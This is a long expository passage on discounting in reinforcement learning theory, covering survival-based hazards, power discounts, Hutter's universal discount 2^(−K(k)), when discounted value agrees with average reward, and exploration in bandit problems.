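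Sozou's agent should not change its preference between two fixed dates as they approach. Suppose that in February it plans to do its taxes on 1 April rather than face a longer job on 15 April. Surviving until 1 April raises the weights of both dates by the same factor, so it should keep to its plan with the same preference as before, because in February it already took into account what it would have learned by then. Many people would put the job off when April comes. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's agent would instead become more determined not to, because by then it estimates a lower hazard. Their conclusion would fit an agent that applies its current hazard estimate to the whole future, like the agent that keeps resetting its geometric factor.

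The survival argument assumes that the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero and that it does not rise as the agent wears out. If the agent knows of a constant risk of at least 0.1% per unit of time, its expected remaining lifetime can never exceed 1,000 units. Halevy points out that human mortality rises with age after childhood, and he analyses an unknown hazard that grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate of 0.1 and the prior is Gamma(2,1), the estimated hazard still falls at first, because the agent learns faster than it wears out. But the estimate levels off at 0.2, so the agent's expected remaining lifetime never exceeds 5 units, however long it has already survived.

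### The exponent, the clock and the young agent

A power discount replaces the choice of γ with the choice of an exponent, and Hutter's 2006 paper gives no argument for 2 over 1.5 or 3. Unlike γ, though, the exponent doesn't depend on how long a step lasts. A poor choice of exponent also does less lasting damage. An agent whose γ is too low never accepts the earlier offer with a wait of N steps, while an agent with a power discount accepts it once it is old enough. The age required is about N/3 steps if the exponent is 1.5, N if it is 2, and 2.4N if it is 3.

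The starting point of the clock is harder to defend. Weights of 1/(k+c)² follow the same curve as 1/k², but the agent starts with its clock at c. Lattimore and Hutter's argument about two-reward worlds shows that two sets of weights lead to the same choices in every environment only if one is a multiple of the other, and these are not. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.5 at step 1 or a reward of 1 at step 2. With c = 0, it takes the 0.5, because the second weight is only a quarter of the first. With c = 100, it waits, because the second weight is 98% of the first. So it matters whether a robot's first step comes when a factory assembles it, when its owner switches it on, or when someone installs its current software. If a repair resets the clock of a quadratic agent aged 10,000, its half-mass horizon drops from 10,000 steps to one.

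Geometric agents don't have this problem, because starting the clock earlier multiplies all their weights by the same number. Ideally, a discount's relative weights would depend on neither where the clock starts nor the length of a step, but no summable discount meets both conditions. If the starting point doesn't matter, each weight is a fixed multiple q of the one before, so the weight at time 2t is q^t times the weight at time t. If the length of a step doesn't matter either, q^t must be the same for every t, so q must be 1. All the weights are then equal, and their sum is infinite.

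The survival reading gives c a meaning, because b in the formula of Schultheis and colleagues acts like time already survived. If an identical machine has run for 999 days without failing, an agent that started with a Gamma(2, 1) prior should now use Gamma(2, 1000). Each failure it learns of would add 1 to the first parameter, so evidence can also raise the exponent. The designers still have to choose a prior, but they can then use evidence to argue about the setting. The effect of c also fades with time, since the half-mass horizon is about k + c and k eventually becomes much larger than c.

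A positive c also makes a very young quadratic agent less reckless. Without it, the weights are 1/(k(k+1)), and the first two steps carry two-thirds of the total. The agent would therefore prefer two steps of perfect reward followed by none forever to two steps of no reward followed by perfect reward forever. By age 100, the next two steps carry only 2% of the remaining weight, but the longer horizon can't undo an irreversible mistake the agent has already made. Setting c to 1,000 gives the newborn agent a horizon of about 1,000 steps. Someone must again choose a time scale, but the agent's horizon grows beyond it with age, which it could not do with a fixed γ.

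In 2003 Hutter thought that a horizon proportional to age might be enough for all practical purposes, but he was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with limiting it this way from the start. His objection to fixed horizons applies again if the waits for better rewards grow faster than the agent's horizon. Suppose that an agent of age t can exchange its steady 0.5 for a perfect future only by waiting t² steps. The exchange is worth t/(t + t²), or 1/(1 + t), to a quadratic agent, so it refuses every such offer after its first step, and the offers become less attractive as it ages. In 2003, three years before he recommended 1/k², Hutter favoured the universal discount 2^(−K(k)), whose horizon grows faster than any computable function. He reasoned that designers who want a more short-sighted agent can still get one by shrinking the later rewards.

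## What is Hutter's universal discount, and how far does it look?

The universal discount gives time step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A step gets more weight if its number has a short description, however far away the step is.

The number 2^1000 has 302 decimal digits, but a program for it only needs the number 1000 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. Most numbers of that size have no program nearly as short. There are 2^1000 whole numbers from 2^1000 to 2^1001 − 1 and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers has a program under 990 bits. If the shortest program for 2^1000 takes 50 bits, then step 2^1000 has a weight of 2^(−50), while almost all of the next 2^1000 steps have weights of 2^(−990) or less.

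### Why the weights have a finite total

The definition uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where each program ends. An endless sequence of coin flips, written as bits, has a 2^(−ℓ) chance of starting with a particular program of ℓ bits. It can't start with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The chances for all programs therefore add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. Different numbers have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^(−K(k)) also add up to at most 1. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the same argument to treat these weights as probabilities. Every number has a program, so every weight is positive and the tail sum never reaches zero.

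No program can compute all these weights, but a program can approximate them from below. It runs all programs in parallel and raises its estimate of the weight at k whenever it finds a new shortest program that prints k. The estimates never fall and eventually reach the true weights, but there is no general way to tell when.

Leonid Levin proved that the weights 2^(−K(k)) are the largest, up to a constant factor, among all summable weights with such an approximation, as Andreev (2017) recounts in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*. For any other such weights w₁, w₂, …, there is a constant C > 0 such that 2^(−K(k)) ≥ C·wₖ for every k. The reason is easiest to see when a program can compute the weights wₖ. If they add up to at most 1, the converse of Kraft's inequality gives each k a codeword of about log₂(1/wₖ) bits, with no codeword the beginning of another. A fixed decoder followed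 by the codeword is then a program for k, so K(k) is at most log₂(1/wₖ) plus a constant. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Solovay Functions* (2009) states the result as an equivalence: for a computable function f, the weights 2^(−f(k)) have a finite total exactly when K(k) never exceeds f(k) by more than a constant.

Dividing each universal weight by the square root of its tail sum gives a summable discount that decays even more slowly, as it does for any other discount. But by Levin's theorem, no program can approximate the new weights from below.

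### Two claims about the horizon

In 2003 Hutter made two claims about this discount without proving either. The first was that it gives the largest horizon of any discount whose reward sum is finite and "enumerable", meaning that a program can approximate the sum from below. Levin's theorem supports this claim if "largest" refers to how slowly the tail sum of the weights shrinks. Any other such discount's tail sum is at most 1/C times the universal one, so it can't stay large after the universal tail sum has become tiny.

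The claim can fail for the half-mass horizon at a particular age. In a programming language where a one-bit program prints the number 1, step 1 has a weight of one half, and the weights of all later steps add up to at most one half. The agent's half-mass horizon at step 1 is then one step, while the weights t^(−1.5) give a horizon of two.

Hutter's second claim was that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. In Andreev's version, for an agent at birth, the step after which less than 2^(−n) of the weight remains grows faster than any computable function of n. This step is about 2^n for the quadratic discount and about e^(2^n) for the near-harmonic discount. For the universal discount, it grows roughly like a busy beaver function. Tibor Radó introduced the first busy beaver function in 1962, defining it as the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with n states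 can print before it halts.

Hutter's claim about how the horizon grows with age needs a different argument. The derivation below, which is not his, shows that the half-mass horizon exceeds every computable bound at infinitely many ages.

Suppose, on the contrary, that some computable function f is at least as large as the half-mass horizon at every age from k₀ onward. Define a sequence of ages by

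kₙ₊₁ = kₙ + f(kₙ)

Each jump covers at least one half-mass horizon, so it at least halves the tail sum. The tail sum starts at no more than 1, so after n jumps it is at most 2^(−n).

But a program can find kₙ from n by carrying out the jumps, so K(kₙ) exceeds K(n) by at most a constant. The weights 1/n² are computable and summable, so K(n) is at most 2 log₂ n plus a constant. The weight at step kₙ is therefore at least c/n² for some fixed c above zero. This weight is part of the tail sum, which gives

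c/n² ≤ 2^(−n)

This is false for large n, because 2^(−n) shrinks much faster than 1/n², so no such f exists. If c were 2^(−20), for example, the contradiction would come at the thirtieth jump.

This argument leaves room for shorter horizons at the ages in between. A related argument covers every age, but with a tolerance that depends on f. Let f be computable and never decreasing. A program for s becomes a program for s + f(s) with some fixed number b of extra bits, so the weight at s + f(s) is at least 2^(−b) times the weight at s. As s runs through t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on, the steps s + f(s) are all different, and none comes before t + f(t). Adding up their weights gives

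Γₜ₊f(t) ≥ 2^(−b) Γₜ

An agent with a tolerance ε below 2^(−b) must therefore look more than f(t) steps ahead at every age t. If f(t) = 2^t and b = 30, this applies to any tolerance below about one billionth.

### How close is it to a near-harmonic discount?

Hutter describes the universal discount as similar to a near-harmonic one. He says its weight at time k is at least a constant times 1/(k log² k) for every k, and at most 1/k for most k.

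The lower bound follows from Levin's theorem, because the weights 1/(k log² k) are computable and summable. The upper bound follows from the finite sum of the universal weights. Let S be the sum of these weights from step N to step 2N − 1. A weight above 1/k in this range is also above 1/(2N), so fewer than 2N·S of the N steps can have such a weight. As N grows, S tends to zero, and so does the share of steps that exceed the upper bound.

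The horizons are nevertheless very different. The near-harmonic discount has a half-mass horizon of about t². Because this is a computable function, the universal discount's horizon exceeds it at infinitely many ages. Adding the weights in blocks, with block n running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, shows the difference. Up to a constant factor, block n has a total weight of 1/n² under near-harmonic weights of 1/(k log² k) and 2^(−K(n)) under universal weights.

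The universal total is at least this large because a program can specify any number in block n by describing n and then listing n more bits. Each of the 2ⁿ weights in the block is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)−n). The total can't be much larger, because Levin's theorem also applies to the block totals, which are summable and which a program can approximate from below.

For block n = 2^1000, the near-harmonic total is about 2^(−2000). If we again assume that K(2^1000) is 50, the universal total is about 2^(−50), up to a constant factor. The universal discount therefore puts far more weight than the near-harmonic one on periods that are extremely distant but easy to describe.

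### What the weights cost

The first drawback is that no program can compute K. If one could, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could search for the first number with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That number would then have a complexity of only a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives this proof and also proves the stronger result that K has no computable lower bound that grows without limit. So if a computable sequence tends to zero, even as slowly as 1/ln ln k, the universal weights rise above it infinitely often. AIXI is already incomputable, so this drawback matters most to anyone trying to approximate the agent. It also limits the theory, since many of Lattimore and Hutter's theorems cover only computable discounts.

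The jumps in the weights are a second drawback. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward on any date. If its weights decrease over time, it takes the reward at once. An agent with the universal discount waits for the remaining date with the shortest program, and that date might be 2^1000. It keeps to this plan because the weights belong to fixed dates. Hutter's 2006 theorems comparing discounted and average reward also don't apply directly to this discount, because they assume that the weights never rise.

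Raising each weight to the highest weight still to come would make the total infinite, so it can't serve as a repair. The next power of two after k has complexity at most about 2 log₂ log₂ k, so every raised weight would be at least a constant times 1/(log k)², and the sum of these terms over all k is infinite.

The discount also depends on the programming language. Hutter (2009) notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that changing the universal machine changes K by at most an additive constant. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and the difference can vary from step to step. Some languages print 2^1000 from a single bit, and a newborn agent using one of them would put at least half of its total weight on that step. Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of both the machine and the horizon, but said that no one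 had proved it.

### A computable discount that never rises

The following construction, which is not Hutter's, gives an agent a horizon that exceeds every computable bound. Its weights are computable and never increase, so it avoids the first two drawbacks.

The weights start at 1/2 and normally halve at each step. A computer runs all programs in parallel and lists those that halt, in order. When a program of ℓ bits reaches the front of the list, the computer keeps halving the weight until it is 2^(−ℓ) or less, then repeats that weight for enough extra steps to add exactly 2^(−ℓ) to the total. It then removes the program from the list and goes back to halving. For example, if the weight is 2^(−10) and the program has 4 bits, the weight repeats for 64 extra steps.

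The ordinary steps add up to 1. The extra steps add up to Chaitin's halting probability, the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs that halt, which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The binary digits of this probability are random, in the sense that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of them.

According to a theorem in *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011), a computable series with a random total converges about as slowly as busy beaver functions grow. Otherwise a program could compute from n a step after which less than 2^(−n) of the weight remained. It could then add the weights up to that step and get about n digits of the total, which a program much shorter than n bits can't do if the total is random. A computable bound on the half-mass horizon would supply such a step, since jumping ahead by the bound n times leaves a tail sum of at most a constant times 2^(−n).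 So this discount's half-mass horizon also exceeds every computable bound at infinitely many ages. Although its weights are computable, its tail sums are not, and neither are the values obtained by dividing by them.

### Shrinking the rewards instead

Hutter's method of making the agent more short-sighted by shrinking its rewards also depends on Levin's theorem. To make the agent behave as if its weights were w₁, w₂, …, a designer multiplies the reward at step k by C·wₖ/2^(−K(k)), which is at most 1 by Levin's theorem. The agent then multiplies the result by 2^(−K(k)), leaving C·wₖ times the original reward. The constant C is the same at every step, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

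A short-sighted agent can't imitate a far-sighted one in this way. To make an agent with γ = 0.95 behave like a quadratic agent, the designer would have to multiply its reward at step 1,000 by about 2 × 10¹⁶, which would push rewards above the limit of 1.

No computable discount bounds every computable target up to a constant factor C. Given a computable discount, a program can search, for each n, for a new step where the discount's weight is below 4^(−n) and give that step a target weight of 2^(−n). The target weights have a finite sum, but at the nth chosen step the target weight is more than 2ⁿ times the discount's weight, so no constant C works.

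The universal discount also makes this adjustment impractical, because the designer needs to know K(k) to calculate it. An environment that gave the adjusted rewards would also reveal K(k), so it couldn't be computable, and AIXI considers only computable environments. Hutter's own formula avoids this by putting the limit on the rewards after discounting. If the rewards are already small enough, the agent can add them up without anyone having to calculate K.

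Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made this approach part of their definition of machine intelligence. They observe that a discount keeps the total reward finite and determines how much sooner and later rewards count. They leave both to the environment by admitting only reward-summable environments, in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then its expected unweighted sum of rewards.

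One objection is that the real universe doesn't limit anyone's rewards in this way. Legg and Hutter reply that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and issues the rewards, and the limit would be part of that system. They suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce it. Someone would still have to choose a discount, but for the goal system instead of the agent.

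Without weights, the agent has no effective horizon. A reward-summable environment can give no reward for any number of steps and then give the full reward of 1, so the agent can never safely ignore the future. The problem of the agent that waits for ever also returns, because its single reward of (k − 1)/k is always below 1, which makes the environment reward-summable. Every policy in this environment still has a value, but no policy is optimal.

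Lattimore and Hutter report that all their negative theorems about learning still hold in this setting, but their positive theorem does not. One of the negative results is that no computable policy becomes optimal, even on average over time, in every computable environment. This still holds because, for any computable policy, one can build an environment that gives a single reward of 1 the first time the agent departs from that policy. An agent that follows the policy never receives the reward, although it could get it at any step, so the gap from the optimum stays at 1. The positive theorem concerns geometric discounting and relies on bursts of exploration that eventually become longer than the agent's fixed horizon. A reward-summable environment can require a longer run of exploratory actions than any given burst provides, and give no reward until the agent completes the run.

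## When does discounted value agree with long-run average reward?

The average reward involves no discount, so it offers a common yardstick for agents that discount differently. In 2006 Hutter worked out when it agrees with discounted value in the long run. Take any sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, … between 0 and 1. Its average up to step t is

Uₜ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ)/t

The discounted value Vₜ is again the normalised sum from step t onward, but without an expectation because the rewards are fixed. Uₜ covers the agent's past and Vₜ its future, and they share only the reward rₜ.

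An agent chooses its actions by discounted value, while a long-term observer sees its average reward. If the two agree in the limit, a theorem about one also applies to the other. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) use this agreement in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. They consider environments in which an agent that has acted badly for k steps can still catch up with an optimal agent, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. For any countable class of such environments, they construct a policy that reaches the best possible long-run average reward in every one. They then cite the 2006 results to extend this to discounted value.

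### Three theorems for decreasing weights

Hutter assumes that the weights never rise from one step to the next. What matters is then how the quasi-horizon, Γₜ/γₜ, compares with the agent's age t. He proves three results:

- If the quasi-horizon is always at least some fixed fraction of the agent's age, and the average Uₜ has a limit, then the discounted value Vₜ has the same limit.
- If the quasi-horizon never exceeds some fixed multiple of the agent's age, and Vₜ has a limit, then Uₜ has the same limit.
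- If Uₜ and Vₜ both have limits, the limits are equal, however the quasi-horizon grows.

The proof that a convergent average gives a convergent discounted value starts by cutting the weights into horizontal slices. Let δⱼ = γⱼ − γⱼ₊₁ be the drop in weight after step j, which is never negative. Since the weights fall to zero, γᵢ is the sum of all the drops from step i onward. The discounted sum can therefore be regrouped by drops:

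γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … = δₜ·rₜ + δₜ₊₁·(rₜ + rₜ₊₁) + δₜ₊₂·(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂) + …

Each bracket is a plain sum of rewards from step t to some later step j. That sum is everything earned up to step j minus everything earned before step t, or jUⱼ − (t − 1)Uₜ₋₁. Substituting this and dividing by Γₜ gives

Vₜ = (1 + c)·A − c·Uₜ₋₁, where c = (t − 1)γₜ/Γₜ

and A is a weighted average of Uₜ, Uₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₂ and so on. At t = 1, c is zero and the discounted value is simply a mixture of averages, a fact that Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, uses to compare different weightings of the same problem. At later steps, the averages still include rewards from before step t, and the second term removes them.

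The growth condition is needed to control this second term. If every average from step t − 1 onward is within ε of a limit α, the formula puts Vₜ within (1 + 2c)ε of α. Since c is t − 1 divided by the quasi-horizon, it stays bounded if the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age. For the quadratic discount, c is always below 1, so the error in Vₜ is at most 3ε. For a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, c is 500 at step 10,001, and the bound is 1,001ε. Even with ε = 0.001, this bound allows Vₜ to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

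For the converse, Hutter writes the average as a mixture of discounted values. A simplified version of his argument uses the relation between one step's value and the next, which gives

Uₜ = (1 + d)·B − d·Vₜ₊₁, where d = (Γₜ/γₜ − 1)/t

and B is a weighted average of V₁, …, Vₜ. The early values have a vanishing share in B as t grows, so Uₜ converges along with Vₜ as long as d stays bounded. This time the quasi-horizon must not outgrow the agent's age.

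For geometric discounts, the converse is true for a much simpler reason. Solving Vₜ = (1 − γ)rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ for the reward gives

rₜ = Vₜ₊₁ + (Vₜ − Vₜ₊₁)/(1 − γ)

If a geometric agent's value Vₜ has a limit, the difference in brackets tends to zero, so the rewards converge to the same limit. If every reward is 0 or 1, the rewards must then eventually be all zeros or all ones.

### Three reward sequences

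Hutter illustrates the theorems with sequences of zeros and ones. The table gives each quantity's limit, or the range in which it keeps oscillating if it has no limit.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

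When rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the geometric value is 1/(1 + γ) whenever the present reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) whenever it is 0. This value never converges, because the present reward has the same share of the weight at every age. At step t, the quadratic agent gives the present reward only 1/(t + 1) of the weight, so its value approaches the long-run average of one half. It is 0.69 at step 1, 0.39 at step 2, and within 0.003 of one half by step 100.

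This does not contradict a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914 and that *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) restates. For any bounded sequence, the average converges exactly when the geometric value does, and to the same limit. The theorem keeps the starting step fixed and lets γ approach 1, so 1/(1 + γ) tends to one half, whereas Hutter keeps the discount fixed and lets the agent grow older.

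The second sequence begins with 1 one, 2 zeros, 3 ones and 4 zeros. Each run is longer than the last but makes up a shrinking fraction of the agent's life. The 99th run consists of 99 ones and starts at step 4,852. From the end of that run onward, the average stays between 0.495 and 0.505. The geometric agent puts more than 99% of its remaining weight on the run, so Vₜ is above 0.99 at the run's first step. When 100 zeros begin 99 steps later, Vₜ is below 0.01. The quadratic agent puts 2% of its remaining weight on the same run, and its value only moves from about 0.505 to about 0.495.

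In the third sequence, the runs double in length: 1 one, 2 zeros, 4 ones, 8 zeros, and so on. Each run is about as long as the agent's life before it. The average forever oscillates, rising to about 2/3 by the end of each long run of ones and falling to 1/3 by the end of the next run of zeros. The value under the quadratic discount oscillates too. The discount's half-mass horizon equals the agent's age, so every run carries exactly half the weight that remains when it starts. The value is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of ones and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros.

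The near-harmonic discount, with weights 1/(t ln² t), does smooth it out. Its tail sum is about 1/ln t, so the run of length 2ⁿ that begins at step 2ⁿ carries only about 1/(n + 1) of the remaining weight. This share shrinks as n grows, so the value tends to one half even though the average has no limit. But convergence is extremely slow. At step 2⁹⁹, a 30-digit number, a single run still carries about 1% of the remaining weight.

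### Why power discounts are the boundary

For a power discount t^(−a), the quasi-horizon is about t/(a − 1), which satisfies the conditions of both theorems, so the average has a limit if and only if the discounted value does. The geometric and square-root discounts have quasi-horizons that become small relative to the agent's age, so a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average, but the converse fails. For the near-harmonic discount, whose quasi-horizon grows faster than age by a factor of ln t, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value, but not the other way round.

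Hutter also proves that neither growth condition can be weakened. For any decreasing discount whose quasi-horizon is sometimes an arbitrarily small fraction of age, he constructs rewards whose average converges but whose discounted value does not. He places runs of ones at such ages, each just long enough to carry half of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.95, for example, a run needs only 14 steps. If such runs start at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, with zeros everywhere else, the average tends to zero, but the value rises above one half at the start of every run.

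If the quasi-horizon is sometimes an arbitrarily large multiple of age, the construction uses runs of ones that double the agent's age. For the near-harmonic discount, these runs can start at about steps e, e⁴, e⁹, e¹⁶ and so on. Each run raises the average reward to at least one half, which then falls to a quarter or less before the next run starts. But the runs' shares of the remaining weight shrink so quickly that the discounted value tends to zero.

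Together, these results show that the two limits are equivalent for a decreasing discount exactly when its quasi-horizon always stays between two positive multiples of the agent's age. Power discounts are the simplest examples, but weights of (1 + ln t)/t² also qualify. The equivalence gives no reason to prefer one exponent over another.

Some discounts meet neither condition. Hutter describes one that follows a geometric curve until its quasi-horizon is a tiny fraction of the agent's age, then a near-harmonic curve until the quasi-horizon is a huge multiple of age, and keeps alternating with ever wider swings. Even so, if Vₜ and the average reward both have limits, the limits must be equal. When the quasi-horizon doesn't stay below any fixed multiple of age, it exceeds the agent's age at infinitely many ages. At those ages c is below 1, so the mixture formula puts Vₜ within 3ε of the average's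 limit. If Vₜ has a limit, it must therefore be the same one.

### What goes wrong if weights can rise

Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and an agent gives every odd step zero weight. Its discounted value is always 0 because it ignores every reward of 1, while the average reward tends to one half. Both limits exist, but they differ. The mixture argument fails here because some of the drops δⱼ are negative, so A is no longer a true average.

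Discounted value and average reward can have different limits even when the weights don't jump abruptly. Hutter's second example uses the smooth weights (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t², whose ratio from one step to the next tends to 1. They rise and fall in ever longer waves that match the runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and are low where the reward is 1. He gives the limit of the discounted value as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, but that is the limit for weights with 1 in place of the 2. For the weights as he writes them, the limit is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, which still differs from the average of 1/2.

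### Maximising one need not maximise the other

All three theorems concern one fixed sequence of rewards, but an agent chooses between sequences, and the one with the highest discounted value today can have the lowest long-run average. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at every step and can, at any age t, switch to a reward of 1 for the next 2t steps, followed by zero forever. A quadratic agent puts two-thirds of its remaining weight on the next 2t steps, so it values switching at 2/3 and not switching at 1/2. It therefore switches at once, whatever its age, and its average reward tends to zero. Hutter's theorems hold for both sequences, since the average and the discounted value both tend to 1/2 without the switch and to zero with it. The agent still switches because it compares the discounted values at its current age, not their limits.

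Making an agent more and more patient doesn't always remove the conflict either. Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a vehicle that starts from rest at position 0 and can accelerate but never brake. Stated with rewards instead of their costs, it earns 1 per unit of time between positions 1 and 2, and nothing elsewhere. Because it never slows down, a vehicle that reaches position 1 at time s must pass position 2 by time 2s. For a lifetime of T, the best plan is to arrive at about T/2 and spend the second half earning, which gives an average of 1/2. With a discount of e^(−λt), arriving at time s earns at most e^(−λs) − e^(−2λs), which is never more than 1/4. The best average stays near 1/2 as T grows, and the best discounted value stays near 1/4 as λ shrinks. This is consistent with Hardy and Littlewood's theorem because the best plan changes with T and λ, and any single plan earns zero in both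 limits.

Lehrer and Sorin found the first example of this kind in 1992. They also proved that the best average and the best geometric value have the same limit if either one converges uniformly, meaning at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. Convergence isn't uniform in the vehicle example, because a vehicle that starts at position 1 with a tiny speed can collect reward for a very long time before it leaves.

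The conflict disappears in a known Markov environment with finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has a uniform value, which means that for any tolerance, some policy comes that close to the best average reward over every sufficiently long lifetime. Renault notes that the best value under any decreasing weights is then close to this uniform value, provided the first weight is a small share of the total. That share is the reciprocal of the quasi-horizon, so a quasi-horizon that grows without limit is enough, even if it grows more slowly than age. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, similarly proves that in finite games between two opponents, a single strategy is nearly optimal for two sets of decreasing weights if they are similar enough. His examples include power weights.

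A fixed geometric factor can also suffice in a finite problem, if it is high enough. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted value is also optimal for the average reward. In deterministic games with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W, a quasi-horizon of 8Wn³ steps suffices. Under the stricter requirement that the policy also stay optimal for every higher discount factor, games that involve chance can require a quasi-horizon on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million for 60 states.

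## When does a growing horizon help an agent learn?

An agent often has to give up reward to find out whether something better is available. We can measure this sacrifice by the share of the agent's remaining discount weight that falls on the steps the experiment takes. For a ten-step experiment, that share is the same at every age under a geometric discount, but it keeps shrinking as the agent ages if the horizon grows.

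### An arm the agent never tries

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose payoffs it may not know. Suppose there are two arms, and the safe one always pays 0.5. The agent has never pulled the other arm. It believes there is a 0.05 probability that this arm always pays 1 and a 0.95 probability that it always pays 0, so a single pull would show which is true.

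With a geometric discount of γ = 0.9, the present step carries 10% of the weight. If the untried arm is a dud, the agent gets nothing now and 0.5 at every later step, which is worth 0.45. Trying the arm is therefore worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, less than the 0.5 from staying with the safe arm.

The agent could also put the experiment off. Let p be the probability that the untried arm pays, and let r = γₜ₊₁/γₜ be the weight of the next step relative to the present one. Pulling the arm at step t instead of step t + 1 affects only those two rewards. If the arm pays, the agent gains an extra 0.5 at step t. If it doesn't, the agent loses 0.5 at step t and gets 0.5 back at step t + 1, where it counts r times as much. Pulling now is better than pulling one step later if

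p > (1 − p)(1 − r)

For γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.095 at every age. The agent always prefers to wait another step, so it never pulls the arm.

For the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)), r is t/(t+2), so the right side is 0.95 × 2/(t+2), which falls below 0.05 after step 36. At step 36 the agent is indifferent between pulling now and pulling one step later, and at step 37 it pulls the arm if it hasn't already. From step 19 onward it prefers pulling at once to never pulling, but it does better by waiting, because the loss from pulling is discounted more at a later step. The agent makes this plan at the start and keeps to it.

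A smaller chance of success, p, only delays the quadratic agent. It tries the arm after step 2/p − 4, which is step 1,996 if p is one in a thousand. A geometric agent never tries the arm if p is below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). That threshold is about 9% for γ = 0.9 and 4.8% for γ = 0.95, so an agent with γ = 0.95 would try the arm in the example immediately. But the threshold is above zero for every γ below 1, so any geometric agent will never try the arm if p is small enough.

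The refusal is correct by the agent's own standards, since it maximises expected discounted reward. But in the one case in twenty where the arm gives a reward of 1, the agent never discovers this and receives 0.5 for ever.

Researchers knew this about bandits long before AIXI. Hutter cites a 1985 book by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt and a 1986 work by Kumar and Varaiya for the general result that, for any γ below 1, the Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck on a worse arm. For geometric discounts, John Gittins had shown in 1979 that an agent can calculate an index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the steady reward at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that reward and pulling the arm. The untried arm above has an index of about 0.34. An arm's index changes only when the agent pulls that arm, so the agent keeps comparing 0.34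 with 0.5 and never pulls the untried arm.

An agent can also abandon a good arm after trying it. Suppose each pull of the second arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and the agent initially considers all probabilities equally likely. If the first two pulls fail, an agent with γ = 0.9 abandons the arm permanently, after the second failure at the latest. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time has a 1% chance of failing on both pulls, so at least 1% of agents would get 0.5 per pull when they could average 0.9. Berry and Fristedt also studied a wider family of discounts, but Hutter points out that the horizons in that family are bounded too, so the problem remains.

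### If any policy can learn, the Bayes-optimal one does

Hutter's 2002 paper gives two theorems on the advantage of a growing horizon. The first concerns any countable class of environments and any summable discount. Suppose that for each step k there is a policy the agent could adopt at that step, and that the values of these policies at step k converge to the optimum as k grows, in every environment of the class and whatever actions came before. Then the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected value under a mixture of all the environments, is self-optimizing too, meaning that its value also converges to the optimum.

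The policies for different steps don't have to fit together. Each can ignore everything that happened before step k and start from scratch. They serve only as a yardstick, and the proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with them:

1. At step k, the agent gives each environment a posterior weight, its prior weight as revised by Bayes' rule. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest possible average value under these weights, so it also has the smallest possible average gap from the optimum. Let D be the average gap of the yardstick policy. The Bayes-optimal policy's average gap is at most D.
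2. If the true environment has posterior weight w, it contributes w times its own gap to that average. The gap in the true environment is therefore at most D/w. If D is 0.01 and w is one quarter, for example, the gap is at most 0.04.
3. As k grows, D tends to zero. Finitely many environments carry almost all the weight, and the yardstick's gap vanishes in each of them. The rest contribute little because no gap exceeds 1.
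4. The weight w doesn't tend to zero. The mixture's probability for the history, divided by the true environment's probability for it, is a quantity that never rises on average when the true environment produces the observations. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, such a quantity converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and this keeps w above some positive number.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* illustrates the theorem with an example. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability one half to that step never coming. With γ = 0.9, the second arm is worth pulling at the start. But if the agent pulls it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103. Another pull is then worth at most 0.455, so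 the agent never pulls it again.

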